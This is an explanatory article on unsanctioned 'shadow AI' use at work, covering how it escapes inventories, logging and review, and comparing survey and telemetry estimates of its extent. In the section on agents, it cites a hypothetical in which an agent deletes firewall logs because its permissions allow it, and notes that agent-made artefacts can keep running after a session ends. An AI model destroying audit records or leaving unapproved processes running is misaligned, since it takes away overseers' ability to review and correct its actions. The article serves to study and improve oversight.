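# Unsanctioned use of AI tools at work and the gap it leaves in oversight

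## Unsanctioned AI use and the records it escapes

Unsanctioned AI use, often called shadow AI, is the use of an AI tool, account or model for work without the organisation's approval. It is a form of shadow IT, the older term for any technology that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. It happens in ordinary offices and in companies that build AI. Most people who do it mean no harm. They have a report to finish or a bug to fix, and a public chatbot is readily available. It is a problem for employers mainly because work done with an unapproved tool usually leaves no log that they can read. Security teams and auditors rely on these logs, which record what people asked a model and what it answered or did.

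### Unsanctioned, undisclosed and unmonitored use

Official definitions of shadow AI are based on approval. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use*, a guidance page for employers, describes it as use "outside of an official policy or approved approach". Researchers often define it more broadly. The literature reviewed in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 32 managers at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure, also counts informal and unmonitored use. This breadth is a drawback because approval, disclosure and monitoring are separate, and an organisation can have any one without the others.

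In a simple case of unsanctioned AI use, a software developer has a question that none of the employer's tools can answer, so the developer asks a public AI site on a phone. Doug Ross of the consultancy Capgemini gave this example in *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, published in Communications of the ACM.

Undisclosed use is AI use that a worker does not reveal, whether or not the tool is approved. One well-documented case involved the consultancy Deloitte, which was reviewing a welfare compliance system for an Australian government department. The department consented to the use of ChatGPT-based tools, hosted on the department's own cloud account, to analyse computer code. Deloitte's team later used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete citations, some of which came out wrong. Deloitte described this in a letter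 that Australia's Department of Finance released as *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). The letter mentions the client's consent only for the code analysis, and Deloitte explained the cause of the errors to the client only after a newspaper asked about them. Because MyAssist was Deloitte's own product, a search for unapproved software at the firm would not have flagged it.

Approved but unmonitored use is AI use that the organisation allows but does not log or review. Some of the infrastructure operators let staff use public AI services on company devices and relied on training and good judgement rather than formal monitoring, so they had no log of that use.

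Sanctioned and unsanctioned use are hard to separate in practice, because an employer may approve a product, an account or a purpose. For example, it may approve a chatbot through the company's account but not through a worker's personal account, which it does not manage. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff had used approved technology, on data they were entitled to see, in ways nobody had assessed.

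### The oversight chain

Oversight of AI use depends on five links, in this order:

1. **Inventory:** a list of the AI tools in use.
2. **Logging:** a stored record of what each tool received and produced.
3. **Monitoring:** a person or program that checks logs or live activity for problems.
4. **Human review:** someone who reads what the monitor flagged and judges it.
5. **Response:** blocking a tool, withdrawing its access, correcting the work or informing the people affected.

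An inventory has to list more than product names. The law firm Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The draft's proposed inventory includes models, agents, data, the interfaces through which programs call a model (APIs) and the keys that give access to them, together with their integrations and permissions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend that organisations keep a registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that are missing from it. They also recommend comprehensive logs, live monitoring, audits that combine human review with automated analysis, and tested incident procedures.

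When an early step in oversight fails, the later ones usually fail too. Nobody sets up logging for a tool that is missing from the inventory, and without logs a monitor has nothing to check. *Shadow IT*, the 2023 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore treats shadow IT as a problem of "unknown assets", where the organisation cannot tell whether the risk is nil or critical. A later step can also correct an earlier one, since web traffic records may reveal a tool that the inventory lacks. Several infrastructure operators discovered unapproved use this way, but the method works only when the use passes through equipment or accounts that the employer controls.

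### Seven routes to an unapproved model

| Route | Links that fail | What the employer may still find |
|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot account in a work browser | Logging; review and response in part | Web traffic, alerts about uploads |
| Private phone | All five | Nothing, unless the worker mentions it |
| AI feature switched on inside approved software | Inventory, monitoring, review; logging in part | The product's ordinary access records |
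| Outside tool with access to company accounts | Inventory, review; logging, monitoring and response in part | The permission, and the tool's visits to the account |
| Script that calls a model service | Inventory, logging, review; monitoring and response in part | An encrypted connection from a general-purpose program |
| Agent on a laptop | Central logging, review; inventory and monitoring in part | Installed files, settings and history on the laptop |
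| Local model | Logging, monitoring, review; often inventory, and response with it | Installed software, downloaded model files |

AI use through a browser leaves the most records. A company's web gateway can record the visit and match it against a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that it cannot discover applications outside the list. Data loss prevention (DLP), software that flags or blocks sensitive data leaving an organisation, may catch an upload. One infrastructure operator reported over 1,300 DLP events in a month, while a manager elsewhere thought such monitoring was effective only "to some extent". The conversation stays in the worker's account with the provider, so a reviewer has an alert but no transcript. The employer can speak to the worker or block the site, but it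 cannot recall the text. Consumer services may store that text or use it to improve their products unless specific privacy controls are in place, according to NCSC advice of September 2026 quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*.

When a worker uses AI on a private phone, the employer doesn't even get an alert. The question never passes through company equipment, and the worker can copy data by photographing the work screen. One manager warned that bans push use onto personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". Under an effective formal bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policy, by contrast, the employer keeps some control over company data on the worker's device.

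Approved software can gain AI features without the worker or the employer deciding to add them. Managers described vendors who turned features on in routine updates and mentioned AI only in small print. The employer's inventory then describes the product as it was before the update. One manager also described AI-generated analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. A monitor that looks for forbidden access would not flag this, so it would never reach a reviewer. Response is the strongest stage of oversight for these features because the employer often controls the settings, and some operators had disabled agent functions in approved products.

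Outside tools with access to company accounts are harder to detect. If a worker lets an assistant read the company calendar or mailbox, an inventory of installed programs will miss the tool because it runs on someone else's servers. This is a good reason to list integrations and permissions, as NIST proposes. The agencies' examples of excessive permission are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The mail system may record the tool's access, but the access looks legitimate, and the prompts and outputs remain with the tool's vendor. Withdrawing the permission stops further access but does not remove data already copied. In the advice reported by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC also warned that an attacker who exploits an agent may gain the data, services and privileges it legitimately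 held.

A script that calls a model service can be a few dozen lines of Python. It has no installer, so the software inventory lists only Python. Network equipment records an encrypted connection, which looks the same as one from an approved application if that application calls the same provider. The script may also go through an aggregator, which resells many companies' models behind one interface, or a relay, which passes requests on under an unrelated web address. In most tools, a single setting switches between these paths. No log of prompts and answers exists unless the script's author chose to keep one or the traffic passes through a gateway that keeps one.

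Commercial agents on a laptop are easier to find than home-made ones. Canale and Soulis looked for six kinds of evidence on one Windows workstation, including running processes, configuration files and past activity. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, left all six. Their own short Python agent left two, a connection to a model service and the command shell it had opened. An inventory can list a known product, but it does not establish whether anyone uses it. The agent's history is stored on the laptop, and no central reviewer will read it unless the employer collects it.

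When someone runs a local model on a laptop with a program such as Ollama, the request and the answer both stay on the machine, so web gateways have no traffic to record. This reduces the danger of a leak to an AI provider, but it does not narrow the gap in oversight, because nobody can later reconstruct what the model contributed to an engineering document or a regulatory filing. One manager said staff had built their own systems for querying documents with a model, and that the organisation found out only when the staff wanted to share them.

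### Why agents differ from chatbots

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is software in which a model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. The tools may include a command shell, the file system, a browser or a connection to other services.

These tools generally act with the user's permissions. If an employee can read a customer database or delete a folder, an agent running under that employee's account can often do the same, and system records may show only the employee's name. An agent can also damage the records themselves. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, someone asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Even intact logs are long and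 repetitive, and some tools act outside the boundary the organisation monitors. A reviewer of agent use therefore has to piece together a sequence of actions across several systems, rather than read a conversation as they would for a chatbot.

Agents also leave things behind. They write scripts, schedule automations, install packages and set up servers under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Nobody approved these products either, and they can go on running after the original session ends. Some of them call a model in turn and can create more. Canale and Soulis express the process as an equation for the stock of unapproved artefacts, X, from one month to the next:

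X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Here A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, ρ is the number of artefacts each of them creates per month, and δ is the share of the stock that the organisation retires or people abandon each month. A fraction φ of the artefacts is itself agentic, and each of those creates σ new ones per month. If σφ is greater than δ, the stock grows exponentially. In the two authors' illustration, raising monthly retirement from 5 to 15 per cent stops the exponential growth, but the stock settles at ten artefacts per employee, ten times the level without agents. They invented these numbers to show the mechanism and know of no measurement of σ. The equation is best read as an argument for finding such artefacts early, not as a forecast.

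It is uncertain how far agents have spread outside official channels. The infrastructure managers, interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026, reported no unapproved agents. I would not put much weight on that, because some of them also described administrators who could install anything and did so without seeking approval, and senior managers are poorly placed to notice a script on an administrator's laptop.

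### Oversight coverage

Oversight coverage is the share of all AI use for work that the organisation logs and can review:

oversight coverage = logged and reviewable AI use ÷ all AI use for work

The organisation can count the numerator of this fraction from its own systems once it chooses a unit. The total depends on whether it counts conversations, users or agent actions, since one instruction to an agent can set off a long series of actions. The denominator is unknown because it includes the uses least likely to leave a record, such as questions typed into private phones, scripts without installers and models that never touch the network. Even with a complete log of the approved assistant, coverage could therefore be high or very low.

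Attempts to estimate the missing part have the same problem. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of its own customers, which reports that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint. The vendor can only compare the tools those teams knew about with the tools its own product found. If both missed some tools, the true share is lower than a third. Counting tools also doesn't measure how much work is done with them, since one overlooked chatbot may handle more company business than twenty listed programs.

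## What employees say in surveys

Asking staff is the most direct way to estimate AI use that leaves no record. Estimates from several large surveys since late 2024 range from about a fifth of workers to two-thirds. Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions and in who was surveyed.

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which University of Melbourne researchers ran with funding from the university and the consultancy KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Employees who use AI were asked how often they had done each of eleven things at work. Of these, 44 per cent admitted to using AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", and 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use, which may have been permitted.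 Both figures include people who answered "rarely" (13 and 19 percentage points respectively).

Neither figure describes the whole workforce. In the same survey, 27 per cent of employees never used AI at work, so 44 per cent of users is about 32 per cent of employees. Canale and Soulis mistakenly quote the 44 per cent as a share of all employees. The global average also gives every country the same weight, with about a thousand respondents from each. Estonia therefore affects the result as much as India does, although regular AI use at work is much more common in emerging economies (72 per cent) than in advanced ones (49 per cent).

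The later surveys are commercial. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that between one-fifth and one-third of the 6,000 employees of large organisations surveyed by Lenovo, the computer maker, used AI outside IT oversight. BlackFog (2026), a security company, put the use of unsanctioned tools at 49 per cent. Cybernews, a security news site, put it at 59 per cent, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Janke's (2026) *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* gives the highest figure, 66 per cent, from PagerDuty, which sells IT operations software. Butler's (2026) *Shadow AI in government* cites a Thomson Reuters report that put the figure at 34 per cent of professionals across industries and 27 per cent in government.

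| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | 32,352 employees in 47 countries, Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | AI users who had ever used AI against policy | 44% |
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults, Aug 2025 | Staff using AI tools their employer had not approved | 59% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 staff of UK and US organisations with over 500 employees, Nov 2025 | Staff using AI tools their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
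| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time staff of organisations with 1,000 or more workers, 12 countries, Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | Staff using AI outside IT's oversight | 20–33% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of $500 million or more, four countries, April 2026 | Staff who used AI although they believed policy did not permit it | 66% |

In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people and reported that 78 per cent of AI users were bringing their own AI tools to work. The figure is still cited, but it includes people whose employers did not object, and it dates from the second year after ChatGPT's release, so it is now only of historical interest.

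### Forbidden, not provided or never discussed

A tool can lack approval because the employer forbade it, offers a different tool or offers none, or because nobody raised the subject. Most of the surveys combine these cases.

The Cybernews survey partly separates employees who break a ban from those who know of none. Although 59 per cent of its respondents used AI tools that their company had not formally approved, only 10 per cent of all respondents said the company strictly prohibited this. Even if everyone in that 10 per cent used such tools, people who knew of no strict ban would still account for 49 of the 59 points. A further 23 per cent of respondents said their company had no policy on the matter, and 16 per cent did not know whether it had one. Another 16 per cent said the company actively encouraged the use of unapproved tools, so they could fairly dispute that their use was unapproved.

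PagerDuty's question is much narrower, since it covers only people who believed they were breaking the rules. It should produce a lower figure than Cybernews's question, but it produces the highest of all. Janke gives the 66 per cent once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI, which may explain a little of this. The figure looks more doubtful still because 48 per cent of the employees who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. Together, the two figures would mean that nearly a third of office staff at these companies have been formally reprimanded over AI, which seems implausible and suggests that some respondents read the questions loosely.

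In the Melbourne survey, 56 per cent of AI users had used a tool at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it, compared with 44 per cent who admitted to breaking policy. People who do not know the rules cannot reliably say whether they have broken them. Only two in five employees reported any policy or guidance on generative AI.

Gallup's polling of American workers in the third quarter of 2025 does not show how many used AI without approval. According to The Decoder, 45 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, while 37 per cent said their organisation had adopted it and 23 per cent did not know whether it had. The share who used AI without knowing of any official adoption could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if everyone in the 37 per cent used it, to 45 per cent, if none of them did. Even workers who knew of an adoption may have used unapproved tools, because adopting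 one AI product does not mean approving others.

Similarly, questions about access don't reliably show whether the employer approved the use. In the Melbourne survey, 70 per cent of AI users worked with free public tools and 42 per cent with tools from their employer. Respondents could select both, and the employer may have approved the free tools. BlackFog found that 34 per cent of its respondents used free versions of company-approved tools, so the company had approved the product but probably not the account. Lenovo's phrase "outside IT's oversight" is broader still, because it could include a tool that the employer permits but does not manage.

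### Whom the surveys reached

In BlackFog's survey, 86 per cent of respondents used AI for work at least weekly, a far higher share than in Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,700 US employees. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that 13 per cent of Gallup's respondents used AI daily and 28 per cent a few times a week, at most 41 per cent in total. Large organisations may well use more AI than small ones, but a difference this large also suggests that BlackFog's survey attracted people who already liked the technology.

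This can greatly change the headline figure. BlackFog found 49 unsanctioned users for every 86 weekly users. If the same ratio held among American employees in general, about 23 per cent of them would be unsanctioned users, less than half of BlackFog's figure. This rough estimate ignores people who use AI less than weekly, but it brings BlackFog's figure into Lenovo's range without assuming any difference in behaviour.

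Some surveys exclude people by design. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* draws on 3,000 office workers, all required to be familiar with AI tools, so its percentages cannot describe workers in general. PagerDuty excluded IT and technology staff, the group in which the Australian infrastructure managers had noticed administrators installing whatever they liked.

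A probability-based sample guards against part of this problem, because the organiser invites people at randomly drawn addresses instead of relying on whoever signs up. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos used such a panel to survey 2,021 American adults in March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of employed AI users on free accounts used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 per cent of those who paid for their own subscription and 76 per cent of those whose employer paid. A good deal of work therefore passes through accounts that employers do not pay for and probably do not manage. This survey has the best sample of those discussed here, but its published results do not separate approved from unapproved use, so they cannot show how common unapproved use is.

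Sponsorship is another reason for caution. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) notes that BlackFog sells products meant to stop unauthorised movement of data, including through "ungoverned AI tools". PagerDuty's article recommends that executives redirect staff enthusiasm into platforms offering "governance and automation at scale". Sponsors that sell such products have a reason to ask a broad question and publicise the largest answer. But commercial interest does not explain the ranking, because Lenovo and Thomson Reuters also sell technology to employers and report the lowest figures. The Melbourne study also had KPMG funding. It deserves the most weight of these surveys mainly because it published its wording and full answer scale, so readers can see how much of the 44 per cent is "rarely".

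### The MIT figure counts companies

The most dramatic figure in circulation comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It found that "workers from over 90% of the companies we surveyed" regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 per cent of companies had bought an official subscription. The first figure counts companies where some workers use such tools and does not show how many workers do.

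The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Take 100 companies with 1,000 employees each. If a single person in each of 91 companies uses a personal chatbot, then 91 per cent of companies have such workers, but fewer than one employee in a thousand is a user. The company figure also rises with the number of people asked. If a share p of workers uses personal tools and a researcher asks n workers, chosen independently, in each company, the chance of finding at least one user there is

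1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each worker independently has a 20 per cent chance of using unsanctioned AI tools, the chance that at least one worker in a group of ten uses them is 89 per cent. A finding of unsanctioned use at "over 90% of companies" is therefore compatible with one worker in five using these tools.

Challapally and colleagues added to the confusion by labelling the same 90 per cent "Employees who use LLMs regularly" in their chart. They also wrote that almost every person used a language model in some form for work, which would include approved use. Elsewhere they say that over 40 per cent of knowledge workers use AI tools personally. VentureBeat reported the finding as 90 per cent of employees, but Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, correctly wrote of workers at more than 90 per cent of companies.

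The sample would not support an estimate for workers because it consisted of interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and survey responses from 153 senior leaders, whom the researchers met at four industry conferences. The researchers acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from the rest. The result is good evidence that personal AI tools have reached most companies like those sampled.

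### Under-reporting and indirect questions

All these surveys depend on people admitting to something that might get them into trouble. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to others, persists even in anonymous surveys. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low for this reason.

One remedy for underreporting is to ask people about others' AI use. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, asked 338 of the university's undergraduates the same questions about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60 per cent said they used AI themselves, while the figure for their peers was about 90 per cent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says the median answer for how often other students used AI was four to five days a week, while the most common answer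 for students' own use was zero to one.

Every respondent is also somebody's peer, so with honest and well-informed answers the two averages should agree. The gap between them has two possible components:

gap = under-reporting of one's own use + overestimation of other people's use

In this survey the two effects add up to 30 points, and the answers alone don't show how much each contributes. In a second survey, the three researchers showed the result to 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Many mentioned shame, or the fear of seeming unable to do the work. The researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a major cause of the gap. The Hechinger Report also describes their alternative explanation, that AI is so visible on campus that students overestimate how common its use is. Students also overestimate their classmates' drinking and drug use. If both explanations are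 partly right, the true share of users is between 60 and 90 per cent.

The yes-or-no answers may also not conflict, because of how the question was worded. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 per cent of the students believed that "the average student on campus uses AI". If 60 per cent of students do use it, then the typical student is a user, and everyone could truthfully say so. The gap in frequency is harder to explain away, so it is better evidence that something is wrong with the self-reports.

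This study does not justify adding 30 points to the results of a workplace survey. Office workers may have less reason than undergraduates to hide their AI use, since a boss may appreciate the shortcut, whereas a student may be confessing to cheating. Where employers praise AI use, some staff may even exaggerate it. The nearest workplace equivalent is in the Melbourne survey, where 47 per cent of AI users said they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate and 63 per cent had seen or heard of others doing so. Under-reporting could explain that gap, but it would also arise if everyone answered honestly, since a whole team can hear about one careless colleague.

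Survey researchers have formal methods for asking about behaviour that people may not admit to. In randomised response, each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person did it. If a share q of the group says "yes", the estimated true share is 2q − 1, so 70 per cent saying "yes" would mean that about 40 per cent had done it. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and the other half see the same list with the sensitive statement added. Respondents report only how many statements apply to them, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share to whom the sensitive statement applies.

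Neither method always works. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on misreporting, focusing on studies that could check individual answers against a benchmark. It found that the usual corrections sometimes fail because they confuse respondents or make the subject seem more sensitive. None of the workplace surveys above reports using such a method or checking its answers against account records.

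### What staff give as their reasons

The reasons employees give most often are practical. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old associate in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida, who consults an AI assistant on his personal phone about once an hour. He uses it when customers ask about supplies he does not know well. Without it, he said, "there would be a lot of shrugged shoulders". It is unclear whether Home Depot approves.

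Many workers say their employer does not provide suitable AI tools. In Lenovo's survey, 22 per cent said their employer provided none. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33 per cent said these fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company offered no approved option, and 60 per cent thought unsanctioned tools were worth the security risk if they saved time.

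Employees may also prefer a familiar tool to an approved one. Challapally and colleagues interviewed a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on specialised contract-analysis software. She kept drafting with ChatGPT because she could steer the conversation until she got what she needed, whereas the purchased tool gave rigid summaries. Habit also plays a part. In PagerDuty's survey, 89 per cent of those who used AI in their jobs had first started using it outside work.

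Employees give different reasons for not disclosing their AI use. PagerDuty found that 39 per cent would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk being told it was not allowed. Among employees who used AI for work, 33 per cent said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leadership, and 29 per cent were unsure whether they had permission. Another 29 per cent said they would not hide it. The reasons people give may not be their actual reasons, and experiments on why people conceal AI use test this better than surveys do.

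Staff do not seem to object to rules as such. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that 70 per cent of Lenovo's respondents would find stricter policies on AI use reassuring, though this does not show that they would obey them. In the Melbourne survey, behaviour such as breaking policy or uploading sensitive company information was most common where staff reported a ban on generative AI (67 per cent), followed by workplaces where a policy guided its use (56 per cent) and those with no policy (33 per cent). Gillespie and colleagues infer that outright bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but a ban also makes every use a breach, and some employers may have imposed one because they had already found a problem.

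### Managers who know and approve

Managers often know about unsanctioned use. In the Cybernews survey, 57 per cent said that their direct manager knew about their use of unapproved tools and supported it. Journal of Accountancy applies this figure only to workers who had shared possibly sensitive information with such tools, while MarketingProfs mentions no such restriction. BlackFog asked about employers rather than managers, and 21 per cent of its respondents expected their employer to "turn a blind eye" as long as the work arrived on time.

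Senior people are also more likely to use unapproved tools. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that in the Cybernews survey, 93 per cent of executives and senior managers used them, compared with 73 per cent of managers and 62 per cent of professionals. The 93 per cent is imprecise because a sample of 1,003 workers cannot contain many executives, but BlackFog found a similar pattern in attitudes, with 69 per cent of presidents and top executives believing that speed mattered more than privacy or security, against 37 per cent of administrative staff. In PagerDuty's survey, 81 per cent thought their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders, as did 78 per cent of senior leaders.

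When a manager agrees to an employee's use of an AI tool, the tool is still missing from the company's inventory. Asking managers to report unapproved tools is also less effective, because many managers have already allowed these tools and use them themselves.

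## What network and account records show

Telemetry, the records that software collects automatically from networks, devices and accounts, does not depend on workers admitting that they use AI. However, it covers only the devices and connections that an employer has chosen to monitor. Most published figures come from security companies that pool their customers' records. These figures suggest that the number of people using AI at work roughly tripled during 2025, and that between about half and two-thirds of them used accounts their employer did not manage.

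### How companies collect the records

A web proxy records the sites that staff visit. If the employer lets it decrypt the traffic, it can also inspect what they type or upload. Netskope, which sells this kind of service, took the figures in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* from anonymised customer records for October 2024 to October 2025. Other products work inside the browser, where they can count prompts and identify which account the person is using. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* uses such data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai recently bought.

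Each data loss prevention (DLP) alert records an event, so a few careless people can produce thousands of them. The total also depends on the employer's rules for what to flag. If an employer adds its first rule about AI sites in March, it will have no AI alerts from February, even if staff were already using those sites.

The simplest way to tell a company account from a personal one is by the email address used to sign in. According to DomainTools, an internet intelligence company, Verizon's 2025 breach report found that 72 per cent of AI users signed in with a non-corporate address, and 17 per cent used a work address but bypassed the company's own login system. The second group is easy to mistake for users of company accounts because anyone can open a free account with a work address. Akamai found that 14.4 per cent of conversations under corporate addresses ran on personal subscriptions.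 Employers usually cannot retrieve those conversations. The type of account also does not show whether the employer approved the use.

### Verizon's figures for company devices

The American telecoms company Verizon published its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* in May 2026, covering the year to October 2025. The report pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including security vendors, insurers and law enforcement agencies. Verizon notes that data on matters other than security incidents, which would include AI use, come from fewer sources. LayerX is one of the contributors, so Verizon's and Akamai's figures may partly describe the same browsers.

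Verizon reports that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. It counts anyone who accessed an AI platform at least once every 15 days as a regular user, so the figure includes people who use it only occasionally. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) specifies that the figure covers AI use "authorized or not". The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly says that employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45 per cent, because that figure includes people who used only the tools their employer gave them.

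Verizon's account figure is closer to a measure of unsanctioned use. It found that 67 per cent of AI users on company devices reached AI platforms through non-corporate accounts, compared with 72 per cent the year before. This looks like slight progress, but there were three times as many users. If the percentages apply to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used AI through a non-corporate account was:

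year before: 0.15 × 0.72 ≈ 11 per cent

2025: 0.45 × 0.67 ≈ 30 per cent

So this group nearly tripled while its share of AI users fell.

Verizon's data loss prevention (DLP) data cover about 4.3 million events in which staff sent material to untrusted destinations without apparent malice. In about 858,000 of these, or a fifth, they sent it to AI tools. Unsanctioned AI use was the third most common non-malicious insider action in the data, and its share was four times that of the previous year. Some of the increase may come from employers adding rules about AI.

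Source code was the most common material by a large margin, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2 per cent of events. Netskope also found that source code was the largest category, at 42 per cent of AI-related policy violations, followed by regulated data such as health and financial records (32 per cent) and intellectual property (16 per cent). Source code came first in both sets of customer data, which makes the finding fairly credible. But Akamai points out that traditional data loss prevention software looks for known patterns, while staff give AI tools snippets, screenshots and loose text. Software can recognise source code more easily than a confidential plan in ordinary prose, so source code's lead may be smaller than it appears.

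Verizon also reports that in the average company more than 15 per cent of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. An extension can read the pages a person opens, including internal sites, even if that person never types a prompt. Because this figure counts only unauthorised tools, it is better evidence of unsanctioned software than the account figures are, but it does not show how many people used the extensions for work. Akamai's count, which also includes authorised extensions, ranges from 9.5 per cent of users in companies with over 2,500 employees to 17.7 per cent in medium-sized ones.

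### Netskope's fall in personal accounts

Netskope recorded a much faster move to company accounts. Over the year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 per cent, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 because some people used both kinds, 4 per cent at the start and 9 per cent at the end. By the end of the year, 38 per cent of AI users had only a personal account and 53 per cent had only a managed one.

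The number of people on personal accounts probably rose, even though their share of AI users fell from 78% to 47%. Netskope says the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. An organisation that began with 100 AI users would have had 78 on personal accounts, and a year later, with 300 users, it would have had 141. This calculation is rough because the account shares, unlike the tripling, may not describe a typical organisation. Netskope's catalogue of AI applications also grew from 317 to more than 1,600 during the year, so it may have counted some existing users for the first time. The effect is probably small because most people use a handful of well-known products.

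The change went further in Europe, where personal-account use fell from 79 to 43 per cent and managed use rose from 28 to 72 per cent, according to Netskope figures reported in Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. The two later figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of European users had both kinds of account. An employer that only counted the licences it had issued would miss these users' personal accounts.

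### Why 67 and 47 per cent can both be right

Timing may explain part of the difference between Verizon's and Netskope's figures. Netskope's 47 per cent is the level at the end of a steep fall. If the fall was steady, the average over the year was about 62 per cent, close to Verizon's single figure of 67 per cent for 2025. But timing cannot explain the whole difference, because Verizon's share fell by only five points from one year to the next.

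The rest probably comes from differences in whose staff the vendors observe. Netskope's customers have already paid for a product that controls cloud applications, and such employers are more likely than most to buy managed AI accounts too. Personal account use also varies widely by AI product. In Akamai's data, more than 60 per cent of ChatGPT conversations ran under personal identities, compared with under 2 per cent for Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses. A vendor's average could therefore change because a few large customers adopted a corporate assistant, even if nothing changed at other companies.

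| Source | What the percentage counts | Result | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | AI users on company devices with non-corporate accounts | 67% | 72% |
| Netskope | AI users with personal accounts, customers worldwide | 47% | 78% |
| Help Net Security, from Netskope | AI users with personal accounts, customers in Europe | 43% | 79% |
| Akamai | AI conversations under personal identities | 47% | – |

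Akamai's 47 per cent is a share of conversations and Netskope's is a share of people, so the match is a coincidence. The average user in Akamai's data had 36 conversations, while the top 5 per cent had at least 144 each and so produced at least a fifth of the total. If heavy users are more likely to have a company licence, the share of people on personal accounts is higher than 47 per cent. Including personal subscriptions under corporate addresses would raise Akamai's figure to about 55 per cent of conversations.

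### Work on consumer ChatGPT plans

AI providers hold records that no employer has. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort a sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. The non-work share of messages grew from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* gives the work share as 47 per cent in June 2024 and 27 per cent in June 2025.

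*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the number of work messages on these accounts more than tripled in about a year. Their share fell because non-work messages grew about eightfold. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the daily total in its title. At 27 per cent, 2.5 billion messages a day would include nearly 700 million about work.

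The share of use that is for work seems to have changed little since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and other use as in line with past trends, and IT Brief New Zealand quotes an OpenAI speaker who put work at about 30 per cent of consumer use.

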